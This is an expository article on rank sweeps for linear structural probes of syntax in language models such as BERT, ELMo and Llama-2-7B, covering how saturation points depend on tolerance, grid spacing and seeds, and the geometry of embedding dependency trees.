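# Rank Sweeps and Accuracy–Complexity Frontiers for Probes of Syntax

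## Syntax trees, word vectors and the distance probe

A distance probe, also called a structural probe, is a small linear map that researchers fit to a language model's internal word vectors so that the distance between two transformed vectors matches the distance between the two words in the sentence's syntax tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* and found that a map that shrinks each vector to 64 or 128 numbers recovers trees about as well as one that keeps all 1,024. This plateau may mean that the model keeps its syntax in a small part of its vector space. It could also arise because trees need few dimensions in the first place, or because the score is insensitive to what extra dimensions add, and in either case it would be poor evidence about the model.

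### Trees as distances

A dependency tree describes a sentence by linking its words directly to one another. Every word except the root, which is usually the main verb, attaches to another word called its head. In "Dogs often chase cats", the root is "chase", with "dogs" attached as its subject, "cats" as its object and "often" as a modifier. A sentence of n words has n − 1 of these links, called edges, so this one has three.

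The path distance between two words is the number of edges on the only route between them in the tree. "Dogs" and "chase" are 1 apart, while "dogs" and "often" are 2 apart even though they are adjacent in the sentence. The path distances between all pairs of words determine the whole tree except the direction of its edges, because linking every pair at distance 1 rebuilds it. We can therefore study grammar through geometry, by checking whether the distances between the model's word vectors match the path distances.

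There is some reason to expect a language model's word vectors to encode syntax, even if the model was never given syntax trees. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post on the 2019 work, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in that order, but the chef is the one out of food. A model that connects "chef" with "was" will predict the next sentence better than one that connects "store" with "was". This is a reason to look for syntax in the vectors, but it isn't evidence that they encode it.

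### Word vectors, layers and probes

A language model represents each word of a text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and recomputes that vector in a series of layers. The vectors are contextual, so "store" gets different numbers in different sentences. The 2019 experiments used ELMo, a recurrent network that passes information along the sentence word by word, and BERT, a transformer in which each layer mixes information from all the words at once. ELMo and BERT-large use 1,024 numbers per word, and the smaller BERT-base uses 768. BERT splits some words into pieces, so Hewitt and Manning averaged the pieces' vectors to get one vector per word.

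Researchers fit a separate probe to each layer, and accuracy depends a good deal on the layer. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) ran distance probes on 32 models and found that accuracy typically peaks in the middle layers, and for most models in the first half of the stack.

A probe is a small, separate model trained to predict linguists' annotations of sentences from the vectors a frozen language model produces for them. If it succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain relevant information, though it is less clear how much this shows. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the score depends on the probe and the annotated data as well as the language model, so a figure like 87.8 per cent can't be interpreted without a comparison. A strong enough probe can also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Manning conceded that a deep network would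 almost certainly parse better than their probe, but they wanted a stricter test, in which a single linear map has to put every pair of words in every sentence at the right distance.

### From vectors to a score

Call the vectors of two words hᵢ and hⱼ, each with m numbers. The probe is a matrix B with k rows and m columns, which turns each vector into a shorter one with k numbers. The predicted distance is the squared length of the difference:

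‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ A (hᵢ − hⱼ), where A = BᵀB

The probe uses squared distances because Hewitt and Manning found that these fit tree distances consistently better than plain ones, though they left the reason open. Taking the square root afterwards does not change the recovered tree, since the order of the distances stays the same. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021) write the same probe without the square in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*.

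The metric matrix A alone determines the predicted distances. Rotating the output of B changes none of them, so infinitely many matrices B define the same probe, and a single row of B has no meaning of its own.

Training looks for the B that minimises this loss:

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d(wᵢ, wⱼ) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Here d is the true path distance, and the inner sum runs over all pairs of words in sentence s. The loss is L1, meaning it adds up absolute errors without squaring them. Dividing by |s|², the number of ordered pairs in a sentence of |s| words, keeps long sentences from dominating the loss. Hewitt and Manning trained for up to 40 passes through the data, in batches of 20 sentences, and cut the learning rate tenfold whenever the loss on held-out sentences stopped improving.

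To turn the predicted distances into a tree, one computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) uses Prim's algorithm, which starts from any word and repeatedly adds the remaining word closest to the tree so far. Other algorithms give the same tree unless some distances are tied.

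Two scores then compare the predictions with the true tree. The undirected unlabeled attachment score, UUAS, is the share of true edges that appear in the minimum spanning tree, ignoring punctuation. The distance correlation, DSpr., also covers longer distances. For each word, it ranks the words in the sentence by their true distance from that word and by their predicted distance, then compares the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation). Hewitt and Manning average the result over sentences of the same length, and then over lengths from 5 to 50 words.

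The loss and UUAS measure different things. A 20-word sentence has 190 word pairs, and the probe trains on all of them, but UUAS counts only the 19 that are edges in the syntax tree.

### A four-word example

Suppose a toy model gives each word three numbers: "dogs" (1, 0, 4), "often" (1, −1, 2), "chase" (0, 0, 0) and "cats" (0, 2, 4). Suppose also that training has arrived at this probe:

```
B = | 1   0    0 |
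    | 0   0.5  0 |
```

B keeps the first number, halves the second and throws the third away. The words land at (1, 0), (1, −0.5), (0, 0) and (0, 1), which gives these distances:

| Pair | Tree distance | Squared distance, raw vectors | Squared distance after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs–often | 2 | 5 | 0.25 |
| dogs–chase | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| dogs–cats | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| often–chase | 1 | 6 | 1.25 |
| often–cats | 2 | 14 | 3.25 |
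| chase–cats | 1 | 20 | 1 |

Starting at "dogs", Prim's algorithm first adds "often", at distance 0.25, then "chase", at distance 1 from "dogs", and finally "cats", at distance 1 from "chase". The edges dogs–chase and chase–cats are correct, but dogs–often is wrong because "often" should attach to "chase". UUAS is therefore 2 out of 3, or 67 per cent. The spanning tree built from the raw vectors has only one correct edge. The third number in those vectors places "dogs" and "cats" closer together, perhaps because both are animals.

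Linking each word to the next, without using any vectors, gives dogs–often, often–chase and chase–cats, which is also 2 out of 3. The probe's score alone therefore doesn't show that it has found something in the vectors.

The absolute errors in the last column add up to 3.25. The loss counts each pair twice and divides by 16, giving about 0.41. The error of 1.75 on dogs–often made the probe miss an edge. Correcting the error of 1.25 on often–cats would lower the loss without changing UUAS. The distance correlation varies from word to word. Leaving out each word's zero distance to itself, it is 0.87 for "cats". For "dogs" it is 0, because the probe puts "often" closer to "dogs" than the verb is. For "chase" it is undefined, because the other three words are all equally far from it in the tree.

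### Rank and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. The B above has rank 2. Its output depends on the first and second numbers but not the third, so two words that differed only in the third number would be at distance zero.

Any linear map amounts to a rotation, then a stretch or shrink along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The singular values are the stretch factors, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. In the example, the singular values are 1 and 0.5. The metric matrix A has the same rank as B, and its diagonal entries are the squares of these values, 1 and 0.25, followed by a zero.

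The number of rows k is only an upper limit on the rank. If we add a third row (1, 0.5, 0) to the example, which is the sum of the first two, the rank is still 2. Rank also doesn't measure how strongly each direction affects the distances. If we replace the 0.5 with 0.001, the rank is still 2, although the map now squashes the words almost onto a line. (The nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, would change.) A probe of rank 64 therefore has 64 directions that affect the distances, possibly only very slightly.

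A probe is full-rank when it keeps every direction in the vector space, which requires B to have at least as many rows as each word vector has components. BERT-large's vectors have 1,024 components, so a square B has 1,048,576 entries, while a B with 64 rows has 65,536.

### The full-rank results of 2019

Hewitt and Manning began with square matrices, free to use every dimension. Their sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text that linguists have parsed by hand, converted to dependency trees. These are the test scores, with the layer number after each model's name:

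| Vectors | UUAS | DSpr. |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain (no vectors) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo layer 0, words without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| Weighted average of the layer 0 vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| Untrained recurrent layer on top of layer 0 | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

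The chain links each word to the next and gets almost half of the edges right, because English words often stand next to their heads. Layer 0 of ELMo has no information about context or even position, and scores far below the chain. The weighted average blends the other words of the sentence into each word's vector, with weights that halve for every step of distance, which is enough to score slightly above the chain.

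The most informative baseline is an untrained recurrent layer, which is the same size as ELMo's but has random weights. It mixes information between words without having learned anything about English. It scores 59.8, and Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly simple departures from the chain. ELMo scores 77.0. Because training separates the two, the 17-point gap is the clearest evidence in the table that a model learns something tree-like from raw text. The comparison with BERT is less direct because the table has no untrained BERT, so some of BERT's lead over 59.8 might come from its architecture.

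Much of the 82.5 comes from short links, which are easy, so the baseline for judging it is above zero. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, tested probes on BERT-large and two models with 7 billion parameters, and found that the probes link two words more readily the closer they are in the sentence. In simple sentences padded with adverbs, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy on that link by 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probes still did far better overall than the chain or the raw vectors.

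The two scores can also produce different rankings. In BERT-large, layer 15 has the best UUAS and layer 16 the best distance correlation, though the margins are small. White and colleagues found a wider split with a non-linear version of the probe, which had the best UUAS in all six languages they tested but the best distance correlation in only two. They attribute this to a fixed limit on the distance the probe can predict, which makes it accurate for neighbours in the tree but imprecise for words far apart. Conclusions drawn from a plateau in UUAS may therefore not hold for distance correlation.

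The absolute numbers are also hard to compare between papers. White and colleagues' own linear probe reached a UUAS of 58.0 in English, using the last layer of a multilingual BERT and a different treebank. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, report 81.5 for BERT-base with a probe of only 64 rows, above the full-rank 79.8 from 2019. Differences in method, rather than the smaller probe, may explain the higher score. They scored the development sentences instead of the test sentences, prepared the text differently, and also took vectors from halfway through each layer, which gave their best result. Their result for a model trained on sentences with the words shuffled is more informative. The same kind of probe, with the same training trees, never got above 9.3, while linking the words of a 20-word sentence at random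 would get about 10 per cent of the edges. The probe evidently cannot build trees from just any vectors, however many parsed sentences it trains on.

Hewitt and Manning also trained a depth probe, in which the squared length of a word's transformed vector approximates the number of edges between that word and the root. The depth probe supplies the edge directions that the distance probe lacks, because the deeper of two linked words depends on the other.

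After the full-rank probes, they cut the number of rows, and the 64 rows from that experiment have since become something of a default. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) uses 64 rows for 13 models with between 1 and 27 billion parameters. Vigneaux and colleagues also use 64, citing the 2019 paper, even for GPT-J, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers. Agarwal and colleagues chose 256. All three groups fixed the number of rows in their distance probes in advance and did not vary it.

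## How a rank sweep is run and what the curves show

Hewitt and Manning arrived at 64 rows through a rank sweep, in which one trains a separate distance probe for each of several values of k and plots accuracy against k. The point where the curve seems to flatten depends on choices that papers often leave unstated.

### Running the sweep

Researchers run the whole sweep on one layer of the language model, because accuracy varies between layers. For each k, they train a new B with only k rows, starting from random values and using the same sentences and loss as for a full-rank probe. They typically double k each time and score every probe on held-out sentences. The language model stays frozen, so only the probe changes along the curve. At k = 1, all the words of a sentence lie on a line, so the spanning tree can only be a chain. At the largest k, B is square and the probe is the full-rank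 one.

Stanford NLP's post describes the matrices with k rows as the probe's hypothesis class, meaning the set of maps it could learn. These sets are nested, because any map available with 64 rows is also available with 65 if the extra row is set to zero. The lowest possible loss on the training sentences therefore can't rise as k grows.

UUAS on new sentences can still fall. Training minimises the error in the distances rather than the number of wrong edges, and it may stop before it reaches the lowest possible loss. A larger B also has more entries that can overfit. Overfitting could therefore cancel out a small real gain and leave the curve flat. Plotting accuracy on the training sentences next to accuracy on held-out ones would help reveal this.

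Gradient descent from a random initialization rarely produces a singular value of exactly zero, so a trained probe nearly always has rank k, but it may barely use some of those k directions. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, made this easier to see by splitting the probe into a rotation and a separate stretch factor for each direction. In most of their experiments, the majority of the stretch factors converged to zero. The horizontal axis of a rank sweep therefore shows the maximum number of directions a probe can use, and finding the number it does use requires checking its singular values.

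A sweep trains a separate probe for each k instead of trimming a full-rank probe down to, say, its 64 strongest directions. The 64-row probe can therefore use directions that the full-rank probe barely uses. When it matches the full-rank probe, some set of 64 directions is enough, though there may be many such sets.

### What the sweeps found

Hewitt and Manning ran their sweep to see how compactly the vectors encode syntax, and found that raising k beyond 64 or 128 gave no further gain in UUAS. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, that is between 6 and 13 per cent of the width. They also noted "with curiosity" that all three of their models (ELMo, BERT-base and BERT-large) seemed to need about the same rank, and left the explanation to future work.

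The models agree on the required rank even though ELMo is a recurrent network and the BERTs are transformers. This agreement could come from something the models have in common, or from the trees, since all three probes had to fit the same trees from the same newspaper sentences with the same loss. A sweep on the untrained recurrent layer would help to separate the two explanations, but Hewitt and Manning report a required rank only for the trained models.

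Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, got the same result on a different treebank. They trained probes on BERT with ranks from 1 to 256, doubling each time, using the English Web Treebank, which consists of hand-parsed blogs, emails, reviews and other web text. UUAS stopped improving at rank 64 or 128, so the result is probably not specific to Wall Street Journal prose. However, the sweep stops at 256, well below BERT's full width, so UUAS could still rise slowly at higher ranks.

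Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, ran a sweep with a more demanding probe on a much wider model. Their Polar Probe is still a single linear map, but it has to recover the type and direction of each edge as well as the distances. It uses the difference between the transformed vectors of two linked words. Training pushes these differences to lie along the same line when two edges have the same type, such as subject or object, and to be perpendicular when the types differ. The difference's direction along that line shows which word is the head.

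They varied the dimension of this probe on Llama-2-7B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and measured UUAS, the accuracy of the edge types, and the labeled attachment score (LAS), which is the share of edges with the right words, direction and type. Performance, including LAS, peaked at around 128 dimensions. They contrast this with older theoretical work on storing symbolic trees in vectors, which predicted that a complete tree would need far more dimensions.

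The peak at 128 dimensions may be partly due to how Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe. They point out that even two dimensions leave room for many different directions, but their loss rewards perpendicular directions, and a k-dimensional space has only k mutually perpendicular ones. With a few dozen types of edge, the labels alone call for a few dozen dimensions. They also describe a peak rather than a plateau. The probe can shrink any direction it doesn't need, so extra rows shouldn't hurt unless training goes wrong or the probe overfits. Overfitting is plausible because a square B for Llama-2-7B would have nearly 17 million entries, and they had only 11,827 training sentences.

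The same range appears in computer code. Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, tried to recover abstract syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest. Unlike dependency trees, these contain labelled nodes, such as "if statement", that don't correspond to any single word. The AST-Probe is trained so that the distance between neighbouring tokens reflects how high in the tree their branches meet, and it predicts the labels from the same subspace. The score is F1, which combines the share of predicted tree parts that are correct with the share of true parts that the probe finds.

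One sweep covered probe dimensions from 8 to 512, using the best layer of each of five models, all with vectors of 768 numbers. The curves for Python were bell-shaped, and those for JavaScript and Go had similar shapes. The best dimension was between 64 and 128 for every model and language.

These curves decline on the right because Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado force the rows of B to be perpendicular and of length 1, so the probe has to keep a direction at full strength or drop it entirely. With all 768 rows it could only rotate the vectors, which changes no distances. In the four-word example, the third number misleadingly placed "dogs" and "cats" close together. An ordinary distance probe could shrink that number, but an AST-Probe with three rows could not. The curves therefore peak at 64 to 128 rows, where the harm from irrelevant directions begins to outweigh the benefit of useful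 ones, though useful directions may remain beyond that point.

| Sweep | Vectors (width) | Target | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Manning | ELMo (1,024), BERT-base (768), BERT-large (1,024) | Tree distances, newspaper text | UUAS | No gain beyond 64 or 128 |
| Pal and Pawar | BERT (768 or 1,024) | Tree distances, web text | UUAS | No gain beyond 64 or 128, tested up to 256 |
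| Diego-Simón and colleagues | Llama-2-7B (4,096) | Tree distances, edge types and directions, web text | UUAS, type accuracy, LAS | Best at about 128 |
| Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado | Five models, mostly trained on code (768) | Syntax trees of programs | F1 | Best at 64 to 128 |

The most informative comparison in the table is between BERT-large and Llama-2-7B. If syntax took up a fixed share of a model's width, Llama-2-7B should need four times as many dimensions as BERT-large, or 256 to 512. It needed about 128, even though the Polar Probe had more to recover. This suggests that the required number of dimensions doesn't grow in proportion to model width, which fits the idea that the trees determine it. However, Llama-2-7B is only one wide model, and it was tested with a different probe and treebank.

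All four sweeps measure how well the probe rebuilds a tree. None of them plots distance correlation, so extra dimensions might keep improving the probe's predictions of long distances after UUAS has stopped rising, and the curves would not show it.

### From a small probe to a small subspace

Hewitt and Manning's main conclusion from the sweep is that the probe's linear map needs only a surprisingly low rank. In places they also make claims about the model itself. Their introduction describes the trees as embedded in a low-rank space, and they write that a larger k intuitively means the model devotes a larger fraction of its capacity to syntax.

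Later writers have often kept only the claim about the model. In the doctoral thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) reports the 2019 finding as showing that BERT encodes syntax in a fairly low-rank subspace. Zhou (2026) sums it up in the lecture *Probing for Structural Representations in Language Models* as "syntax lives in a low-rank subspace!" Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado take their own sweep to mean that the models use only a small part of their space, and few resources, for syntax.

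The sweeps don't support this last step. If a model stored the same tree geometry twice, in two separate sets of 64 directions, a 64-row probe could read one copy and recover the trees as well as any larger probe. The curve would flatten at 64, even though syntax would occupy 128 directions, or 640 with ten copies. A sweep measures how many directions are enough for the probe, but it doesn't measure how much syntax is in the rest. To test for that, one could remove the 64 directions the probe uses and train a new probe on what remains.

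A rank sweep can't show whether the model itself uses those directions, because it doesn't involve changing the model's vectors and observing how its behaviour changes. Zhou warns about this later in the same lecture, and distinguishes between information that some probe can decode, information that a linear map can decode, and a representation that the model relies on. A rank sweep adds detail to the second of these by estimating what rank the linear map needs.

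### Where exactly does the curve flatten?

The saturation point is the smallest rank at which accuracy is within a stated tolerance of the best accuracy at any rank. Without a tolerance the term has no fixed meaning, and "no further gains" doesn't supply one. The following curve is invented, for a model whose vectors have 1,024 numbers:

| k | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
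| UUAS (invented) | 63.0 | 72.0 | 77.5 | 80.2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 81.4 |

The saturation point of this curve varies sixteenfold depending on the tolerance. The best score is 81.6, at k = 512, so with no tolerance the saturation point is 512. A tolerance of 0.2 points gives 256, 0.5 or 1 gives 128, 2 gives 64, and 5 gives 32. One point of UUAS is about one edge in every five sentences of 20 words. Looking at a graph, most people would probably say that the curve levels off at 64 or 128.

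The saturation point also depends on the spacing of k. With a tolerance of one point, it is 128 in this example. If only 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 were tested, it would be 256, because the score at 64 is 1.3 points below the best score in that sweep. A finer grid might include k = 80, and if the score there were 80.7, the saturation point would be 80. When k doubles at each step, a saturation point of 128 means only that the true value is probably between 65 and 128.

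Chance also affects the results, because each probe starts from random numbers and a different random seed gives a slightly different score. Suppose a second set of runs gives 80.5 at k = 64 and a best score of 81.3. The gap shrinks from 1.4 points to 0.8, and the saturation point moves from 128 to 64. Comparing every score with the best one also introduces a bias, since the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. If four probes on the plateau were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest would on average be about 0.3 points too high. This bias pushes the saturation point up, especially when the tolerance is small. Averaging scores over several seeds at each k reduces the problem. Hewitt and Manning mention neither repeated runs nor a tolerance.

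The rank at which layers are compared can change which layer is chosen, and therefore which saturation point is reported. Suppose a neighbouring layer of the same invented model scores 79.2 at k = 32, 80.6 at k = 64 and 81.0 at every higher rank. Its saturation point, again with a tolerance of one point, is 64. A researcher who compares the two layers at full rank will choose the first (81.4 against 81.0) and report a saturation point of 128, while one who compares them at k = 64 will choose the second (80.6 against 80.2) and report 64. This is a concern for the AST-Probe because Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado picked the best layers using 128 dimensions and then ran the sweep on those layers, which favours layers that do well at about that size.

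These caveats don't change the broad finding that a few dozen to a couple of hundred directions recover trees about as well as a thousand. But they mean we shouldn't read much into the difference between ranks 64 and 128, or into two models sharing the same value when each rank tested is double the last.

### Rank as a convention

The sweeps in the table date from 2019 to 2024. More recent studies, such as those with 64 or 256 rows described earlier, have tended to use a single fixed rank. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks*, use 200 dimensions for every score they report, whether the target is syntax, speech sounds or the meanings of nouns. They also train two-dimensional probes for visualization. For a large hierarchy of noun meanings, they found that two dimensions placed the biggest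 categories well, but the smaller categories and the exact links needed more dimensions. Two ranks are too few for a sweep, but this result shows that a low-rank probe can recover the broad structure of a tree while getting its details wrong.

A fixed rank makes sense if all models need roughly the same number of dimensions, but it is riskier if that number grows with width. Orhan and colleagues compare models whose vectors range from 512 to 5,120 numbers, so 200 dimensions amount to 39 per cent of the narrowest and 4 per cent of the widest. If wide models needed more than 200, the cap would make them look worse at syntax than they are. The Llama-2-7B sweep suggests that 200 is enough, but performance peaked at 128, so 64 may be too low. In the invented curve, stopping at 64 lowers the score by 1.4 points, about half the gap between BERT-base and BERT-large in 2019.

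How much this matters depends on what a study uses its probes for. Chen and Chin's models reach a peak UUAS of between 0.56 and 0.67, and we can't tell from their paper whether more rows would raise those figures. They argue that the overall level isn't important for their purposes because they use the same probe to compare different kinds of sentence. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the missing directions wouldn't raise UUAS more for one kind of sentence than another.

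Agarwal and colleagues come closest to checking their choice of 256 rows. They also trained a version of the orthogonal probe that keeps every dimension of the model, and tested how well each probe's accuracy predicted the models' scores on a grammar test. The full-width probe did no better, which they took as a sign that its additional dimensions were superfluous. But neither probe's accuracy was a useful predictor. Across the whole test, the adjusted R², a measure of the share of variation explained, was 0.049 for the 256-row probe and 0.035 for the full-width one. Two probes can be equally poor predictors of grammar scores even if one recovers trees much better. A more direct check would be to train the same distance probe with 512 rows and see whether UUAS goes up.

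## How many dimensions a tree needs, whatever the model

Probes of ELMo and the two BERTs may require similar ranks because of the trees. A tree of n words needs exactly n − 1 dimensions if squared distances have to equal path distances, whatever the language model. Fewer dimensions are enough if only the spanning tree has to be right, or if the probe can make a few mistakes. In the second case, a probe of rank 64 can succeed even if the model spreads its syntax over all its dimensions.

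### An exact fit takes n − 1 dimensions

Take three words a, b and c in a path of two edges. Write u for the step from a to b and v for the step from b to c. In a perfect fit both steps have length 1, and the squared distance from a to c is 2. But that squared distance is also

‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2u·v = 2 + 2u·v

so u·v must be zero, which means the two steps are perpendicular. Now add a third edge with step w. The ends of the path are three edges apart, so

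‖u + v + w‖² = 3 + 2(u·v + v·w + u·w) = 3

We know u·v and v·w are zero from the two-edge case, so u·w must be zero too. The same argument works for longer paths. Once all the closer pairs of edges are perpendicular, the only product left is the one between the first and last edges, and it must also be zero.

Any two edges of a tree are the first and last edges of some path. All n − 1 edge vectors are therefore perpendicular to one another, and each needs its own dimension. No more dimensions are needed, because each word's position is the root's position plus the edge vectors along the path from the root to that word.

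In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) give a recipe for such a fit, which they call a Pythagorean embedding. The root goes at the origin, and each other word goes one unit from its head along an axis that no other edge uses. For "Dogs often chase cats", this puts "chase" at (0, 0, 0), "dogs" at (1, 0, 0), "often" at (0, 1, 0) and "cats" at (0, 0, 1). Adding "black" before "cats" requires a fourth axis and puts "black" at (0, 0, 1, 1). Its squared distance from "dogs" is then 3, the number of edges between them in the tree.

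Their analysis also suggests why squared distances worked better than plain ones, which Hewitt and Manning had left open. With plain distances, "dogs", "often" and "cats" would each have to be 1 from "chase" and 2 from one another. Two of them can be placed on opposite sides of "chase", but then no position works for the third. Coenen and colleagues prove that for any power of the distance below 2, some tree has no exact fit, so 2 is the smallest power that works for every tree. This makes squared distances a natural choice, though it doesn't prove that BERT's training led to them for this reason.

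A 50-word sentence needs 49 dimensions for an exact fit, and a probe with 64 rows has room to fit any sentence of up to 65 words exactly. This may be one reason different models plateau at similar ranks. As k grows, it passes the length of more sentences, so fewer can benefit from another row. The gains would run out near the length of the longest sentences that are common, whether the model is a recurrent network or a transformer.

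However, real probes are far from an exact fit, and an approximate fit can need many fewer dimensions, depending on the tree's shape. In a perfectly embedded 50-word chain, the best three dimensions retain 83 per cent of the summed squared distances between words. In a star, where 49 words all attach to the same head, they retain only 6 per cent. (The spread along each principal axis is the reciprocal of a nonzero eigenvalue of the tree's Laplacian, the matrix with each word's number of links on the diagonal and −1 for each linked pair.) Sentences fall between these extremes. The n − 1 bound therefore gives only a rough idea of the rank at which a curve might flatten.

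### A correct spanning tree takes fewer

A perfect UUAS requires the right spanning tree but not the right distances. *How Close is a Tree to a Euclidean Minimum Spanning Tree?* (Antić, Glišić and colleagues, 2026) states the condition in terms of "bad pairs". Two unlinked words are a bad pair if they are closer together than the longest link on the path between them. If there are no bad pairs, the true tree is a minimum spanning tree. In the earlier four-word example, "dogs" and "often" were a bad pair. Their squared distance was 0.25, less than the squared length of 1.25 for the link from "often" to "chase", which the probe missed.

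Geometers have studied which trees can be drawn without bad pairs when the words can be placed anywhere. The main obstacle is a word with many links. Two links that meet at an angle of less than 60 degrees always produce a bad pair, because the distance between their far ends is less than the length of the longer link. A plane therefore has room for at most six links around a word. Monma and Suri (1992), in *Transitions in Geometric Minimum Spanning Trees*, proved that every tree with at most five links per word can be drawn in the plane without bad pairs. King, in *Realization of Degree 10 Minimum Spanning Trees in 3-Space*, proved the same in three dimensions for trees with at most ten links per word.

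| Dimensions | Every tree works up to | No tree works above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 links per word (a chain) | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |

Some trees with a six-link word fit in the plane and others don't. Antić and colleagues note that telling them apart is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. King left open whether every tree whose most-linked word has 11 or 12 links fits in three dimensions, and conjectured that some with 11 do not.

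A word with ten links has a head and nine dependents, which is more than words in ordinary sentences usually have. Three dimensions would therefore be enough for a perfect UUAS on almost any sentence if a probe could place the words freely. In the rank sweeps, probes keep improving far beyond k = 3, so they evidently cannot place words freely.

One reason is that a geometer makes a new drawing for each tree, whereas the probe applies the same matrix B to every sentence. A two-row probe on BERT-large has only 2,048 parameters, and changing them to rearrange the words of one sentence also moves the words of all the others. For two rows to be enough, the model's vectors would already have to contain the drawings, in the same two directions for every sentence.

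The drawings also conflict with the distance probe's loss, which pulls every link towards length 1. Monma and Suri make room for each new level of the tree by shrinking its links. If the links at the root have length 1, those at the next level have length 0.07, and those two levels below that are about ten million times shorter than the root's. With every link at length 1, a plane soon fills up. If the root has five links and each of its neighbours has four more, 26 words lie within two links of the root, but a circle of radius 2 cannot hold 26 points that are all at least 1 apart.

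### Random projections

The case that matters most for rank sweeps lies between these extremes, where one map serves all sentences and has to get most links right. A map chosen at random can do this with few dimensions. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, for any n points and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, some linear map into a constant times (ln n)/ε² dimensions multiplies every squared distance between the points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. A random matrix achieves this with high probability. The number of dimensions needed doesn't depend on how many the points had originally (*An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, 2021), so it is the same for BERT-base, with 768 dimensions, as for a model with 5,120.

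Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, quote an explicit version, in which it is enough to have

k ≥ 24 ln n / (3ε² − 2ε³)

Suppose a 50-word sentence has a perfect Pythagorean embedding. The map might shrink a distance of 2 to 2(1 − ε) and stretch a distance of 1 to 1 + ε. To keep every two-edge distance longer than every link, 2(1 − ε) must be at least 1 + ε, so ε can be at most 1/3. The formula then gives k = 363. Rojo and Nguyen improve on the bounds in the literature by 13 to 30 per cent, and even a 30 per cent reduction would leave about 250 dimensions.

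These figures are well above 64. But the lemma guarantees that all 1,225 distances in the sentence are approximately preserved at once, for any arrangement of 50 points. *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma is optimal for linear dimensionality reduction* (2014) shows that for some arrangements no linear map can do much better. A probe doesn't need such a strong guarantee, because a few badly distorted distances would make it get only a few links wrong. It is more useful to know how often a random projection badly distorts a distance.

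### A reference curve

The following calculation is an illustration and doesn't come from a published experiment. Suppose the word vectors of every sentence form an exact Pythagorean embedding, but different sentences use different directions. Together the sentences span the whole vector space, so no small subspace holds the syntax of all of them. We multiply all the vectors by a random matrix with k rows, whose entries are independent normal variables with variance 1/k, and build the spanning trees from the projected vectors.

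In the original space, the links of a sentence are perpendicular and have length 1. The random matrix turns them into independent random vectors, each with k normal coordinates of variance 1/k. The squared distance between two words m edges apart therefore averages m, with a standard deviation of m√(2/k). At k = 64, the squared distance between words two edges apart averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Coenen and colleagues call the same arrangement a "random branch embedding", built by attaching each word to its head with a random step. Their paper prints the standard deviation as √(m/2k), which seems to be a slip, since it doesn't follow from the distribution in their own proof.

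Let u and v now be the projected steps along a two-edge path. The distance between the ends of the path is shorter than the first link if ‖u + v‖² < ‖u‖², which simplifies to

‖v‖² + 2u·v < 0

Each coordinate contributes v² + 2uv to the left side. This is a quadratic form with the matrix [[0, 1], [1, 1]], whose eigenvalues are 1.618 and −0.618, the golden ratio and minus its reciprocal. Rotating u and v to the matching axes turns the contribution into 1.618p² − 0.618q², where p and q are independent normal numbers with equal variance. Summing over the k coordinates, the condition becomes

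Σp² / Σq² < 0.618 / 1.618 = 0.382

The ratio on the left follows the F distribution with k and k degrees of freedom, so the chance of this error is the probability that F(k, k) is below 0.382. For k = 2 this is 0.382/1.382, or about 28 per cent. The second row of the table below gives the chance for other values of k. The third row gives it for a blurred code, in which the links still have length 1 but the two-edge squared distance is 1.5 instead of 2, which raises the threshold from 0.382 to 0.6.

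| k | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect code | 28% | 10% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.008% | below 0.00001% |
| Blurred code | 38% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |

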